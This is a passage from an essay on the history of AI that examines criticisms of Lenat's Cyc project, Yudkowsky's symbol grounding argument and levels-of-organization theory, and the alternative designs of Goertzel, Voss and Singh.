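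Still, critics did apply the complaint to Cyc. Yuret (1996), in *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, thought the project had a respectable goal but an inadequate method. He blamed its insistence on explicit knowledge, a single uniform framework, and deduction as the main way of drawing conclusions. The philosopher Jack Copeland (1997) went into more detail in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, testing the published design against a puzzle that McDermott and Steve Hanks had devised in 1986.

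An assassin loads a gun while Freda is alive. Two minutes later he fires it at her head from point-blank range. The store contains these rules:

- A living person whom someone shoots in the head with a loaded gun dies.
- Normally, a loaded gun that nobody fires is still loaded two minutes later.
- Normally, a living thing is still alive two minutes later.

Any child knows that Freda dies. But the rules also allow a second story, in which Freda stays alive, as living things normally do, so the gun must somehow have become unloaded. Each story breaks one "normally" rule, and logic gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

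Guha's solution was for Cyc to prefer the version of the story whose changes have known causes. Cyc has an assertion that shooting people causes death, so it picks the right version if it has no assertion about what causes guns to become unloaded. Copeland pointed out that this works only until someone tells Cyc that taking the bullets out of a gun unloads it. Cyc can't rule out unloading just because the story mentions a shot and doesn't mention anyone taking the bullets out. The story also doesn't say that the gun was still loaded when it was fired, which is what Cyc has to work out.

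If Copeland is right, this is a problem for Lenat in particular, because his whole plan assumed that more knowledge makes a system more sensible, yet here one true and very ordinary fact stops it from getting the answer. The example shows that Guha hadn't found a better rule, but one could still exist.

Copeland found a similar problem in Cyc's basic categories. Lenat and Guha defined a substance such as gold as the set of all its instances. If all the gold in the universe vanished except Copeland's gold teeth, the substance gold would, by that definition, be the same thing as the set of his gold teeth. He predicted that such shortcuts would do little harm while Cyc's store of knowledge was small, but more as it grew.

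These criticisms address Cyc more directly than McDermott's original paper did, but they concern its design rather than its results, which were hard to find. According to dblp's listing of *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 61* (1993), the journal ran six reviews of Lenat and Guha's book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*, including one by McDermott, followed by a 26-page reply. Elkan and Greiner's (1993) review of the book discussed how anyone might validate the claims about Cyc's performance, which was still an open question nine years into the project.

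### Starting from perception and action

Another group of critics thought Lenat had started with the wrong part of the problem. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, argued that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and react to their surroundings, and very little time to get from there to language and expertise. He inferred that moving and reacting were the hard part. His robots had layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, and no central description of the world. Brooks was attacking symbolic AI as a whole, and his evidence came from insects and robots, not Cyc's results.

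The philosopher Andy Clark uses Cyc as an illustration in *Being There* (1997). He contrasts it with a cockroach, which can tell the puff of air from an attacking predator apart from an ordinary breeze, and takes account of nearby walls when it runs. Describing this as knowledge would take a long list of facts, but the cockroach has no such list. Hooker, in a review also titled *Being There*, quotes Clark's conclusion that intelligence is rooted in "the tuning of basic responses to a real world". The cockroach shows that sensible behaviour doesn't always require stored facts, but stored facts might still produce the kind of understanding Lenat wanted.

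Lenat wanted a program that could read, not a robot, so the question is whether reading depends on having a body. Dreyfus argued that it does, using one of Lenat's own examples: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." If the second sentence is changed to "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" refers to the window instead of the dog. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining themselves in Mary's place. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that layers of metaphor in ordinary language rest on basic bodily ideas such as up, cold, pain and containment, and Dreyfus was surprised that this didn't bother them.

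They replied that Cyc needed only descriptions of perceiving, feeling and moving, detailed enough for it to understand people who do these things. In the television debate, the counterexample to Dreyfus was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings, a body that other people moved around, and a lifetime of conversation. This is a good answer to the claim that her case proved Lenat right, but it doesn't establish that the body was necessary. Language models, which have no bodies, now resolve sentences like the ones about Mary quite reliably. The argument from embodiment was therefore wrong about reading, but this doesn't support Lenat's claim that people had to write the knowledge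 down.

### Judgement among imperfect choices

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Hiltzik in 2001 that intelligence was about "making decisions based on imperfect knowledge and among partially good choices". He did not believe that it rests on having vast numbers of facts.

His program Copycat shows what he meant. It solved puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to?" There is no letter after z, so the obvious rule can't be applied. You might answer xyd, or you might notice that the alphabet has the same structure read backwards and answer wyz. Neither is simply correct, but most people find wyz more elegant, and knowing more facts about the alphabet won't help you see that.

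Lenat would have said that many apparent failures of judgement are just missing facts. Thompson describes a car loan program that approved an eighteen-year-old who claimed twenty years of job experience. Basic facts about age and work would be enough to catch that error, without a subtle sense of analogy. Lenat treated values in the same way, and asked whether anyone would let a robot around the house if it didn't understand the relative value of a moth and a baby. But that case is easy because one choice is so much better. Hofstadter was talking about cases where you can't settle the ranking in advance, and for those Cyc had only its rules for comparing arguments. Some of these were crude. Under one rule, Cyc chose the argument with fewer steps, but Copeland noted that a short argument is no more likely than a long one to reach a true conclusion.

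Hofstadter was rejecting the premise of the project, and would presumably have said the same in 1984. He did not cite Cyc's missed dates.

### The inductive argument

Somebody planning a seed AI could accept almost everything above, because the objections are to hand-entered knowledge or to logic, and a builder could avoid both. Brooks and Hofstadter still designed their systems' mechanisms by hand, and Doyle wanted people to specify more of an agent. Even Dreyfus took an interest in neural networks, though he wasn't sure that they would become intelligent either.

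The inductive argument applies more widely because it doesn't depend on knowing why Cyc failed. Lenat had a better record than nearly anyone who might try next, and his backers funded him for well over a decade. In 1990, he and Guha put their chance of success at 50 to 60 percent and predicted a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by the early years of the next century. He was badly wrong about how long each stage would take. A small group of programmers with much less money, no comparable results and equally confident timelines should expect to do worse.

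Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, once announced that AI would be substantially solved within a generation, but in 1982 he called it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. The people who knew the field best kept underestimating the problem, so a newcomer's sense that it is tractable is weak evidence.

How far should Cyc's failure move someone? That depends on how likely Cyc was to succeed if the approach was sound. Take a person who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that building general intelligence by hand is feasible with the means of the time. Suppose they also think that, if it is feasible, a project like Cyc had a 60 percent chance of getting there by 2000. When Cyc doesn't, their 50 percent should fall to about 29:

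```
0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29
```

Someone who thought the approach was 50 percent likely to be sound, but gave even a sound project only a 10 percent chance of success, would lower the 50 percent to about 47 after the failure. Cyc's results therefore count less against Lenat's approach under his later, more pessimistic odds than under his odds of 1990.

Guha and Lenat had written that a failure might show whether the symbolic approach was flawed, and if so how. Copeland doubted this, because the project might simply collapse under the difficulty of the task and teach people little about its assumptions. This weakens any argument from Cyc that symbolic AI is impossible. It gives a team of six little reassurance, though, because the same task could defeat a project of Cyc's size without anyone being able to identify why.

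The weaker point in the induction from Cyc to a seed AI is the assumption that the two projects are alike. Their designs have little in common, and if Cyc failed because nobody can type in enough facts, that is no reason to expect a project that doesn't try to do so to fail. But in both cases a small group is confident that it has identified the missing ingredient and can say roughly when the machine will be ready. Cyc is therefore better evidence against predictions of when a seed AI will be ready than against the possibility of building one.

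Skeptics on the Extropians list could make this sort of argument without mentioning Cyc. In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave 2020 as his most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superhuman intelligence, and 2006 as the most optimistic date for his own project. Anders Sandberg, another regular, complained that such discussions lacked calibration, meaning that people weren't checking their ideas against how technology usually develops. He pointed out that progress doesn't necessarily come in jumps, and that when one group knows something, others are probably close behind. Lyle Burkhead was ruder in his reply on 29 March, comparing the participants to Scientologists and telling them they were too far out in fantasyland to affect the physical world.

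Neither man cited Lenat, though we can't tell from one exchange how often others on the list did. Bradbury brought Cyc up a year later, but as an admirer. Hanson didn't make his case against small teams until 2008, and he based it on Lenat having been right rather than on Cyc having failed. To answer Hanson, a seed AI builder has to show that architecture matters more than Lenat believed, while answering the induction requires identifying what specifically went wrong with Cyc and showing that the new design doesn't have the same problem.

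## Yudkowsky's reading: Cyc's symbols had nothing beneath them

Yudkowsky thought he knew exactly what was wrong with Cyc. He summarized his view on the Extropians list in July 2001, in a thread about Hiltzik's article. One member hoped Cyc would help with translation and speech recognition. Another, Mike Lorrey, remembered Yudkowsky telling him that getting computers to understand words was one of the biggest problems in AI, and thought that if Cyc had solved it, things must be going well.

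Yudkowsky replied on 12 July that he had told Lorrey nearly the reverse. He argued that Cyc did not understand the sentences its staff typed in, because it did not understand the words. Given "the ball is red", a program can correctly work out that "red" is an adjective applied to the noun "ball", but this doesn't help if it has no visual system, no notion of redness drawn from things it has seen, and no typical image of a ball. Cyc recorded which symbols went together, and sometimes how they fitted into a chain of causes, but by human standards the symbols had almost no content.

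He made an exception for words about logic and networks, saying Cyc *might* understand "before", "after", "cause" or "supercategory". "Supercategory" is the clearest case, because Cyc's store contains a hierarchy of categories and the engine climbs it from surgeon to doctor to person. The thing the word refers to therefore exists inside the machine, whereas nothing in there behaves like a ball.

Lenat thought Cyc needed more assertions. If Yudkowsky was right, Cyc's symbols would still have had nothing beneath them with ten times as many. But someone could accept Yudkowsky's view and still hope to design a mind, provided they designed whatever belongs beneath the symbols.

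### Five levels

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, set out what he thought belonged there. He wrote the paper for a book that Ben Goertzel was co-editing, which came out in 2007. It divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below:

- Code is the program and its data. In people, this level is neurons.
- Sensory modalities are systems such as sight and hearing, which pick out edges, textures, motion and so on.
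- Concepts are patterns that a mind abstracts from experience and keeps. Someone with the concept of red can recognise red things, and can also picture red grass.
- Thoughts are arrangements of concepts, much like sentences, that build or change a mental image. The mind makes each one for the occasion.
- Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

Yudkowsky had already described most of this scheme on the list in April 2001, using the example of a green hotdog. "Hotdog" calls up an image in the visual part of the brain, and "green" changes its colour. He thought most of the power of the representation was in the resulting picture. Traditional AI programs had the arrangement of words, but in place of each concept they had only a token, a label in the program's memory.

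Cyc's assertions correspond roughly to the level of thoughts, and the level directly beneath them is code. Yudkowsky considered leaving out the levels in between in this way the most damaging mistake in the history of AI.

He tried to show how much was missing by asking readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. His mind had to pick out a triangle's shape and ignore its colour and the thickness of its lines. Because triangles are flat and light bulbs aren't, it then had to switch to a pyramid. A glass pyramid has sharp edges that could cut someone, so his mind rounded them off. All this took less than a second, and he was aware of only a few flashes of it.

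Yudkowsky had used the same example against Cyc in September 2000. A triangular light bulb has four or five sides, he wrote, and "Cyc wouldn't know that." Cycorp could have fixed this case by adding a rule that a solid object described by a flat shape is a pyramid. But a triangular sandwich is also solid and isn't a pyramid, so someone would then have to write a rule for sandwiches. A person who has seen light bulbs and sandwiches doesn't need these rules.

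The light bulb exercise illustrates well how much mental processing two ordinary words can require, and nothing in Cyc's published design does that processing. The exercise doesn't prove that the five levels exist. Yudkowsky admitted that introspection is unreliable, and offered the exercise only as an introduction to his ideas.

His more careful argument concerned knowledge about movement. If two people are travelling the same direct route and one passes the other, the one who passed is now closer to the destination. A system like Cyc needs an assertion that says this, and others for every similar fact about routes. Someone who can picture two dots on a line can see which one is closer. Yudkowsky complained that people kept confusing this ability with a microtheory of vision, which is a set of statements about seeing. The visual system works through processes that behave in some ways like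 the things a person sees, rather than through statements.

### A lookup table for addition

Yudkowsky's best-known argument against this style of AI is a story about arithmetic. A research team wants a machine that can add, but nobody on the team knows how a computer does it. So they type in facts: two and two make four, twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. Suppose the machine has to handle any two 32-bit numbers, meaning numbers written with 32 ones and zeros. There are 2^32 possibilities for each, so the number of facts is:

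```
2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19
```

That is about eighteen billion billion entries. Up to 2001, Cyc had gained an average of roughly 80,000 assertions a year. At that rate the table would take more than 200 trillion years to fill.

A real processor doesn't store any sums. It can work from right to left, one column at a time, and carry a one when it needs to:

```
  010101   (21)
+ 010000   (16)
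  ------
  100101   (37)
```

In each column it handles two digits and possibly a carry. That makes eight combinations, so eight short rules, used 32 times, replace the entire table.

In Yudkowsky's story, the people who don't know about the columns develop a field of research. They worry about the "common-sense problem" for addition and start internet projects to collect all the detailed knowledge that addition requires. Their philosophers explain that the token for thirty-seven has meaning because it refers to thirty-seven objects in the world, while their system designers assume it gets its meaning from its relations to other tokens. Futurists blame the failures on slow computers. In a later version, *Artificial Addition*, teams of experts enter the facts into pocket calculators by hand.

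Yudkowsky wrote in the 2002 paper that "to some extent this is an unfair analogy." He pointed out that even if a team that didn't understand addition would end up in this mess, that doesn't prove that AI researchers got into theirs the same way. He also thought the analogy was unfair to the imaginary team, because their table would at least contain real regularities. A Martian who studied the table could work out that it was about arithmetic. Yudkowsky didn't think the Martian could work out what a semantic network was about from its web of tokens joined by labelled links.

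The analogy is unfair to Cyc in a way he didn't mention. Cyc's rules have blanks in them, so one rule can cover a huge number of cases. Logic can also express addition very compactly. If "next" means the following whole number, two rules are enough:

```
x + 0 = x
x + next(y) = next(x + y)
```

A logical language could store the rules of addition, and a suitable inference engine can derive any sum from them, though slowly. The imaginary team's problem is therefore that they haven't found the rules, which *Artificial Addition* explains by supposing that nobody in their world has.

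The analogy applies to Cyc only if common sense also has a compact underlying process that people had failed to find. This is plausible for objects moving in space, since a fairly small simulation of shapes and forces can produce endless facts about them, and nearly all of Yudkowsky's best examples involve things you can picture. It is much less obvious that such a process exists for promises, insurance, or why Wellington might have been sad about Napoleon.

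### Renaming the tokens

Anyone who reads the word "chair" in a knowledge base knows what a chair is, and can easily assume that the program knows too. To guard against this mistake, Yudkowsky proposed replacing every token in a semantic network with a random name. He claimed that no one could then tell whether G0025 used to mean hamburger or chair.

Yudkowsky got the test from Drew McDermott, who mocked his colleagues' labels long before he attacked logic. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's 1976 advice to a researcher who has named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher should rename it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. Yudkowsky credits McDermott in a later essay, *Truly Part of You*, and adds that the English names "don't grow back" if you delete them.

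Lenat had used the same test himself to argue *for* Cyc. In the 1985 article, he and his colleagues took the medical rule about a patient who says yes to a doctor's question and rewrote it as it might appear to an expert system: if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, conclude F002(B,C). They thought this made it obvious how little the system understood. They allowed that it might understand "the result was", but not "has". Yudkowsky later made a similar exception for logical words.

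Their solution was to connect the labels, so that "patient" would no longer be isolated once Cyc had linked it to people, services, health and hundreds of other entries. They assumed that the entries in Cyc were "nothing more than their set of interconnections". Yudkowsky and Lenat therefore agreed that a small network fails the test, but Yudkowsky thought a large one would fail too.

Yudkowsky's reason came from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains, Harnad asked in 1990 whether a machine could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead it to more Chinese words, never to the things the words are about. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is whatever connects a symbol to its object. Researchers had been arguing about it for some time. In *Foundations of artificial intelligence*,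 an essay revised in 1990, Kirsh listed five disputed assumptions of the field, including the idea that you can study thinking without solving the grounding problem.

A commenter on Hanson's 2008 post about Cyc gave the best reply, borrowing an idea from codebreaking. A very short coded message could have many meanings, but past a certain length only one reading makes sense. The commenter thought that a knowledge base, too, might have only one sensible reading once it was large enough.

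If we rename every term in "the cat is on the mat," we get "G1757 is in relation G1758 to G1759," which could just as well mean that the dog is under the sofa. But a large knowledge base will contain other assertions about G1757, perhaps including one that describes the shape of a cat's pupils, which rules out dogs. "Pupil" has a random name too, but other assertions may state that pupils are part of the eye and that eyes respond to light. With enough of these assertions, only one interpretation will fit the real world, though finding it might take an enormous amount of computing.

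Whether Cyc had enough assertions for this depends on the concept. In 1995, by Lenat's figures, it had about ten hand-written axioms per concept. An axiom usually mentions more than one concept, so a typical concept probably appeared in more than ten. Others must have appeared in only one or two, and the commenter conceded that the argument is weak for those.

Still, Yudkowsky was too confident in claiming there would be no way to tell a hamburger from a chair. People eat one and sit on the other, and a large knowledge base would contain many facts about eating and sitting. If the Martian can recognise arithmetic from its regularities, it might recognise furniture too.

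However, anyone who solves the puzzle does it by comparing the network with a world they already know, which Cyc couldn't do. The reply therefore shows only that Cyc's tokens might have definite meanings, not that Cyc could use those meanings to recognise a cat or learn something new by watching one. How much this matters depends on the job. Cyc didn't need to recognise oil to answer a question about oil shipments, because the person asking already knew what oil was. Learning by reading, which was Lenat's plan, may not require recognising anything either, and language models later made that look much more likely.

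*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, suggests a position between the two. It points out that a reader who already knows enough of the words in a dictionary can learn the rest from their definitions. On this view, Cyc needed some way of connecting a basic vocabulary to the world, but not a visual image for every concept. With that connection, its million assertions might have been useful.

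Yudkowsky wouldn't have accepted this as a repair. He criticised researchers who started with a semantic network and attached senses to it afterwards, because he thought symbols were made of sensory patterns. That is a much stronger claim than Harnad's, and Yudkowsky had less evidence for it. In the slides *Getting meaning off the ground* (2008), the philosopher Aaron Sloman rejected even the weaker idea that all simple concepts have to come from experience of examples. He thought Kant had refuted it in 1781.

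The case of the patient Madeleine, which Dreyfus's opponents had used against him, is also a problem for the 2001 post. She had been blind from birth, so she had no image of redness, but it would be odd to claim that she didn't understand "the ball is red" at all. Yudkowsky allowed in 2002 that an AI might have different senses from people. Like Yudkowsky, Peter Voss, who was building his own system, thought that senses were necessary to ground concepts.

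### What a programmer could still design

Yudkowsky was working on grounding before he had the five levels. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, in September 1998, he announced a half-finished guide to building a seed AI. Its table of contents has a section titled "Grounding (vs. symbols and stochastics)" right after the one on seed AIs, followed by others on specialised modules and how to combine them into a model of the world. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, in May 2000, he announced a new version with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." By version 2.2, in 2001, he was describing thoughts built from concepts, concepts from senses, and senses from code.

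None of this made him give up on designing a mind. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) he rejected the idea that AI needed only "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge", a fair summary of what Lenat and Feigenbaum believed. He thought AI needed a huge amount of original design, and he hoped to have a seed AI by 2010 or preferably 2005. At first he expected to need an industry of outside programmers. After the Singularity Institute started in 2000, he added a note that a private team might manage it, because he now understood the problem better.

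In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued that programmers could write the senses directly, since people are born with most of that machinery, but shouldn't write the concepts. People are born with a visual system that can learn to recognise butterflies, but not with any knowledge of butterflies. He called confusing the two the second-worst error in AI. He thought even a programmer who understood the levels would make a poorer butterfly concept by hand than the system could make from seeing butterflies.

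Yudkowsky gave two further reasons against typing knowledge in. The AI may be unable to change or extend content it could not have produced itself. It will also have missed everything it would have learned on the way to that content, including related ideas it could have used later. Both reasons apply to Cyc. But he treated hand entry as a separate mistake from leaving out the lower levels, which he blamed for the grounding problem. He would let programmers supply a few concepts to start the system, if it replaced them with its own as soon as possible.

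This meets part of the inductive argument's challenge, because it names a specific fault in Cyc and proposes a design intended to avoid it. But the design was far from complete. Yudkowsky used the word "symbolstuff" for whatever concepts are made of. It had to match things the system sensed, combine with other symbolstuff to give results like the pyramidal light bulb, and be simple enough for the system to learn from experience. He warned that meeting all three requirements at once would be far harder than meeting them separately, and he didn't provide anything that met them. If you apply McDermott's test and rename symbolstuff G0026, you are left mostly with a list of things G0026 would have to do.

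Jim Fehlinger noticed the danger in April 2001 and told Yudkowsky on the list that his layers were too close to the fallacy he accused others of, that of suggestively named tokens. Yudkowsky answered that there were four layers of different behaviour above the code, and that he would deal with another if the theory turned out to need one. In the same message he said that at least a third of his lead over everyone else in the field came from refusing to get morally attached to theories.

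### The regret over Eurisko

Yudkowsky disliked Cyc but admired Lenat's earlier program, Eurisko. *The Plan to Singularity* calls it the best existing example of a seed AI, and of any AI. In December 1999, Yudkowsky reported in *EURISKO article obtained* that he had got hold of a paper by Lenat he had been trying to find since he was about fourteen. He still hadn't seen Eurisko's source code, although he knew where a printout was. He thought that if the code were public, a thousand programmers would be playing with it.

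Others on the list agreed. When Yudkowsky asked that July whether a better programming language or a reusable core like Eurisko was more important, one member replied that Cyc looked increasingly like a failure and had consumed Lenat's brilliance. The member thought that if Lenat had kept working on Eurisko, perhaps trying to make it learn from experience like a baby, it might have developed common sense for itself "rather than having to have it spoon-fed".

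By 2002 Yudkowsky had turned the regret into a criticism of the whole field. Eurisko's rules had parts that the program could change separately, and almost nobody had used the idea again, apparently not even Lenat in Cyc. Yudkowsky guessed that this was partly because the code was unavailable and the design was too complicated to copy in an afternoon. He also blamed what he called physics envy, the hope that a single principle will explain intelligence. Researchers with that hope treat an earlier program as a failed theory instead of taking useful parts from it.

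The complaint about Cyc is only partly right. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues suggested leaving Cyc running overnight to look for interesting analogies, as they had done with Eurisko. Cyc's original language was also close to RLL, which Lenat had helped design and used for Eurisko. Cyc's language described its own parts in its own terms, so Cyc could in principle reason about itself. Lenat at first intended to reuse some of Eurisko, but the rules that rewrote themselves never became central to Cyc.

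It is also doubtful that more work on Eurisko would have produced common sense. By Yudkowsky's own standard, Eurisko's tokens were as empty as Cyc's. It could win a war game with them because the rule book defined everything that mattered about a ship. This fits his exception for logical words, but it gives no reason to think that Eurisko could have handled balls and kettles. A version that learned like a baby would have needed senses, and building those would have been a new project.

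A seed AI might avoid this problem by starting with computer programs. Yudkowsky called source code the natural habitat of AI and wanted to give his system a sense for it that people lack. The objects of that sense would already be inside the computer, so the system could begin improving itself without knowing what a chair is. This makes his plan more coherent than it first seems, though the system would still eventually have to learn about the world outside programs.

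In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko had lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He and Lenat both thought Eurisko had run out of ideas because it was missing knowledge, but they disagreed about whether people could supply that knowledge by typing it in.

### Could Cyc have proved him wrong?

Yudkowsky's 1998 guide came out several years after Cyc had missed its date for learning by reading, so he was explaining a disappointment that was already visible. If Cyc had started reading on schedule and understood what it read, that would have been strong evidence against his diagnosis. But Cyc's slow progress fits his diagnosis, Dreyfus's different reasons for expecting it to fail, and the simpler view that Lenat had underestimated the amount of typing.

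Yudkowsky recognized that past failures alone were weak evidence that intelligence needs senses. In the 2002 paper, he noted that the failed attempts to build intelligence without senses were also attempts to build it without two legs. He thought the argument had to rest on a specific account of what senses do.

If that account were right, Cyc should have been noticeably better with order, cause and category than with colour, shape and movement, and someone could have checked this. But Yudkowsky never specified what would count as understanding "ball", so he could have attributed even a hundred correct answers about balls to links between tokens.

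*Truly Part of You* suggests a test that depends less on the word "understand", which is to delete something from a system and see whether the system can recover it. Suppose Cyc's store includes the conclusion that Wellington was alive after Napoleon died. If someone deletes it, the engine can derive it again from the rules. If they delete the rule that people have to be alive to be aware of things, an employee will probably have to type it in again. Cycorp could have measured how much of the store Cyc could recover. Yudkowsky would have predicted that most of the basic rules were unrecoverable. Lenat would probably have agreed for the early years, since he expected Cyc to start finding its own rules only later.

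The clearest disagreement that Cyc's own records could have settled was about the number of rules. If common sense comes from something like a simulation, people who try to write down its results should keep needing new rules, just as the addition team does. Lenat and colleagues predicted in 1985 that the need for new common-sense entries would fall steeply. They wrote that if it didn't, they might have to connect Cyc to a set of simulations of the world to stop the store from "continuing to explode in size".

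## How other builders explained Cyc and what they tried instead

Yudkowsky blamed Cyc's empty symbols. Others building intelligent systems at the time blamed something else, such as Cyc's inability to learn, the size of its staff or the strictness of its logic. Each had a design meant to avoid the fault they saw.

### Webmind and Novamente

Ben Goertzel thought Cycorp had stopped trying to build a mind. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) wrote that Cyc would once have been one of his competitors in building what he called real AI, but that it had changed its goals well before he founded his company in 1997. He thought it now had a somewhat useful database and a fairly ordinary inference engine, but he saw no research programme for turning these into something that could act and create on its own.

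One of Lenat's own staff came close to confirming this, though Lenat would have rejected it. In May 2002 Stephen Reed of Cycorp wrote to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started for people interested in seed AI. He listed what Cyc still lacked, including learning from reward, goal-directed behaviour, tasks it set itself, a robust understanding of English, and code that could modify itself. He admitted that ten assertions per term was far fewer than an AI would need.

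Reed said Cycorp's researchers naturally believed the knowledge base was the key. Cycorp would first give Cyc a vocabulary for describing its own behaviour, then let Cyc's assertions control that behaviour, and finally develop the result into a seed AI. Eighteen years into the project, Cycorp had not yet taken any of these steps.

Goertzel's alternative, Webmind, was a network of small programs he called actors. They looked for patterns in data and in each other, and could create, change or delete other actors. In Goertzel's view, the idea that birds fly is grounded to the extent that a mind still holds memories of particular birds flying. A mind that remembers seeing birds fall doesn't have to deduce that they can. But no finite mind can keep all its memories, so most of its ideas end up poorly grounded, and it needs reasoning to work with them. On this account, ungrounded statements like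 Cyc's were a normal part of a mind, but Cyc had nothing else. Goertzel told the Extropians list in May 2001 that it was a mistake to ignore either logic or self-organising systems.

Webmind employed 50 scientists and engineers at its peak. It ran out of money in late March 2001, when investors were abandoning technology start-ups. A few weeks later, Goertzel wrote that with new funding his team could take 9 to 24 months to finish a program that knew what it was and held intelligent conversations. He expected it to be rewriting its own code a couple of years after that. Neither happened, and in February 2002 he was recruiting for a successor with a 300-page design and was "not terribly optimistic" about finding anyone (Goertzel 2002, *New Novamente team members sought*).

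Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, thought Cyc's contents might one day be useful to a mature AI, but that such knowledge was only a small part of what a mind needs. They also considered Cyc weak at every kind of inference except deduction. Their own system, Novamente, was designed to draw uncertain conclusions as well. From the facts that IBM is a US company and makes computers, it could tentatively infer that US companies make computers. If Widgco is a US company that sells widgets in Mexico, and Jim runs a US company that does the same, it could infer that Jim might run Widgco. Each statement had a probability and a weight of evidence, which formulas used to calculate the values for the conclusion. Lenat's group had given up certainty numbers because people were making them up, but Novamente would calculate most of its own.

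Goertzel and Pennachin allowed knowledge to be entered by hand, using a formal language similar to CycL but simpler. They expected this to supply well under 1 percent of the system's knowledge, with the rest coming from databases and interaction with people.

One of Goertzel and Pennachin's plans shows how their approach differed from Lenat's. A user asks for profitable companies from the United States that sell their services to schools. A program has to link "their" to the companies and not to the United States, which is the same kind of problem as in Lenat's example of the police and demonstrators. Lenat would have added facts about companies. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted expert users to ask the same question in both English and the formal language, so that Novamente could compare the two and interpret similar sentences better. But they had not yet built the part that would handle English,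 and in practice Novamente mostly analysed biological data.

In 2008 Goertzel's group released some of the code as an open-source project, OpenCog. He developed it for many years, but it has not produced general intelligence. By 2007 he and Pennachin were warning readers that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are "highly chancy". His 2001 forecast is a good example, and it supports the skeptics who told seed AI builders to distrust their own timetables. It is weaker evidence about the design, since Webmind closed before anyone had finished it.

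### Voss and learning like an animal

Peter Voss also criticised Cyc by name, in a part of *Essentials of general intelligence* that he wrote with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. They doubted that facts about cats and dogs could mean much to a computer that had never encountered an animal, which was essentially Yudkowsky's objection. They also complained that Cyc had no mechanism for acquiring knowledge by itself. This mattered more to Voss than to the others because he defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle, and by that definition storing more facts would not make Cyc more intelligent.

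Voss argued that if general intelligence is possible, most of the work of entering knowledge by hand is wasted, because a generally intelligent system will collect the knowledge itself and keep it up to date. Lenat also expected Cyc to do this eventually. They disagreed about whether a machine could start learning when it knew almost nothing, and Voss's argument assumes that it could.

Voss's evidence was that apes and young children learn flexibly without formal logic. He thought that human thinking required only modest additions to the abilities of the higher animals. He therefore postponed language and logic, calling them a "costly sideshow" at that stage, and set out to build a system that learned like an animal. Brooks had made a similar argument for robots, but Voss used simulated worlds because they were cheaper.

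Voss's prototype stored patterns from its simulated senses in a single network, with no separate database of facts. It merged patterns that were nearly alike and deleted those that turned out not to matter. Voss planned to try it on several unrelated jobs. As a security monitor, it would learn what a building normally looked like by watching it. A trainer would show it examples of minor problems, which it should report as yellow, and it should report anything else unusual as red. It would then have to adapt to a different building without reprogramming. In another test, it would learn the names of at least a hundred objects from a trainer.

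Voss acknowledged that other programs had done such things many times. He wanted to show one system doing all of them with no code written for any particular task. That is a sensible test of generality, but a system could pass it and still be unable to learn from a book. Lenat expected ignorance to be the obstacle to that kind of learning.

Voss and Legg also replied to the inductive argument, saying that the field had mostly abandoned general intelligence rather than tried it and failed. Voss joked that 80 percent of AI researchers didn't believe in general intelligence, 80 percent of the rest didn't think machines could have it any time soon, 80 percent of those left worked on narrow problems anyway, and 80 percent of the remainder had a poor conceptual framework, which leaves one researcher in 625. If so few people had tried, the failures up to 2000 were a small sample. But Cyc was by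 far the largest attempt in that sample, so this reply does little to discount the evidence from Cyc.

They also thought Novamente shared some of Cyc's faults. Goertzel's team had written its reasoning methods by hand, so those methods contained meanings the system had not learned from its surroundings. Goertzel saw this mixture of hand-written and learned knowledge as the main strength of his design.

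Voss's company did not get from animal-level learning to human-level intelligence. It turned to automating telephone calls for businesses under the name SmartAction. Voss later started another company, Aigo, to continue the original work.

### Open Mind Common Sense

Push Singh, a doctoral student of Marvin Minsky's at the MIT Media Lab, thought Lenat was right about what needed doing but had too few people to do it. In *Open Mind Common Sense*, Catherine Havasi, who worked with Singh on his project, dates its start to 1999. Singh (2000) announced the project's website in *Open Mind Commonsense Corpus* on 7 September 2000, with all its data free to download. Sean Morgan had told the Extropians mailing list about Singh's "CYC-like project" three days earlier.

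Singh's essay *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* (2002) calls Lenat "doubly a hero", for attempting Cyc and for persisting despite his critics. But Singh estimated that common sense involves hundreds of millions of pieces of knowledge, and after nearly two decades Cyc had 1.5 million. He didn't believe any single group could close that gap. However, every ordinary person has common sense, and more than a hundred million people were using the web. If each of them contributed one piece, he wrote, the problem could be solved.

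Singh let visitors to the website write in English because they were not going to learn CycL. The site offered about 25 activities. In some, people completed sentences such as "A hammer is for ____". In another, they read that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, then wrote down what else they knew. They answered that Bob wanted to feel better, that people with colds sneeze, and that the doctor might have worn a white coat.

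Singh used English partly for convenience, but his better reason was that people disagree about what a word like "vacation" covers, so a precise logical term for it will not match what all the contributors mean. He thought any knowledge base with many authors, including Cyc, would have to cope with ambiguity.

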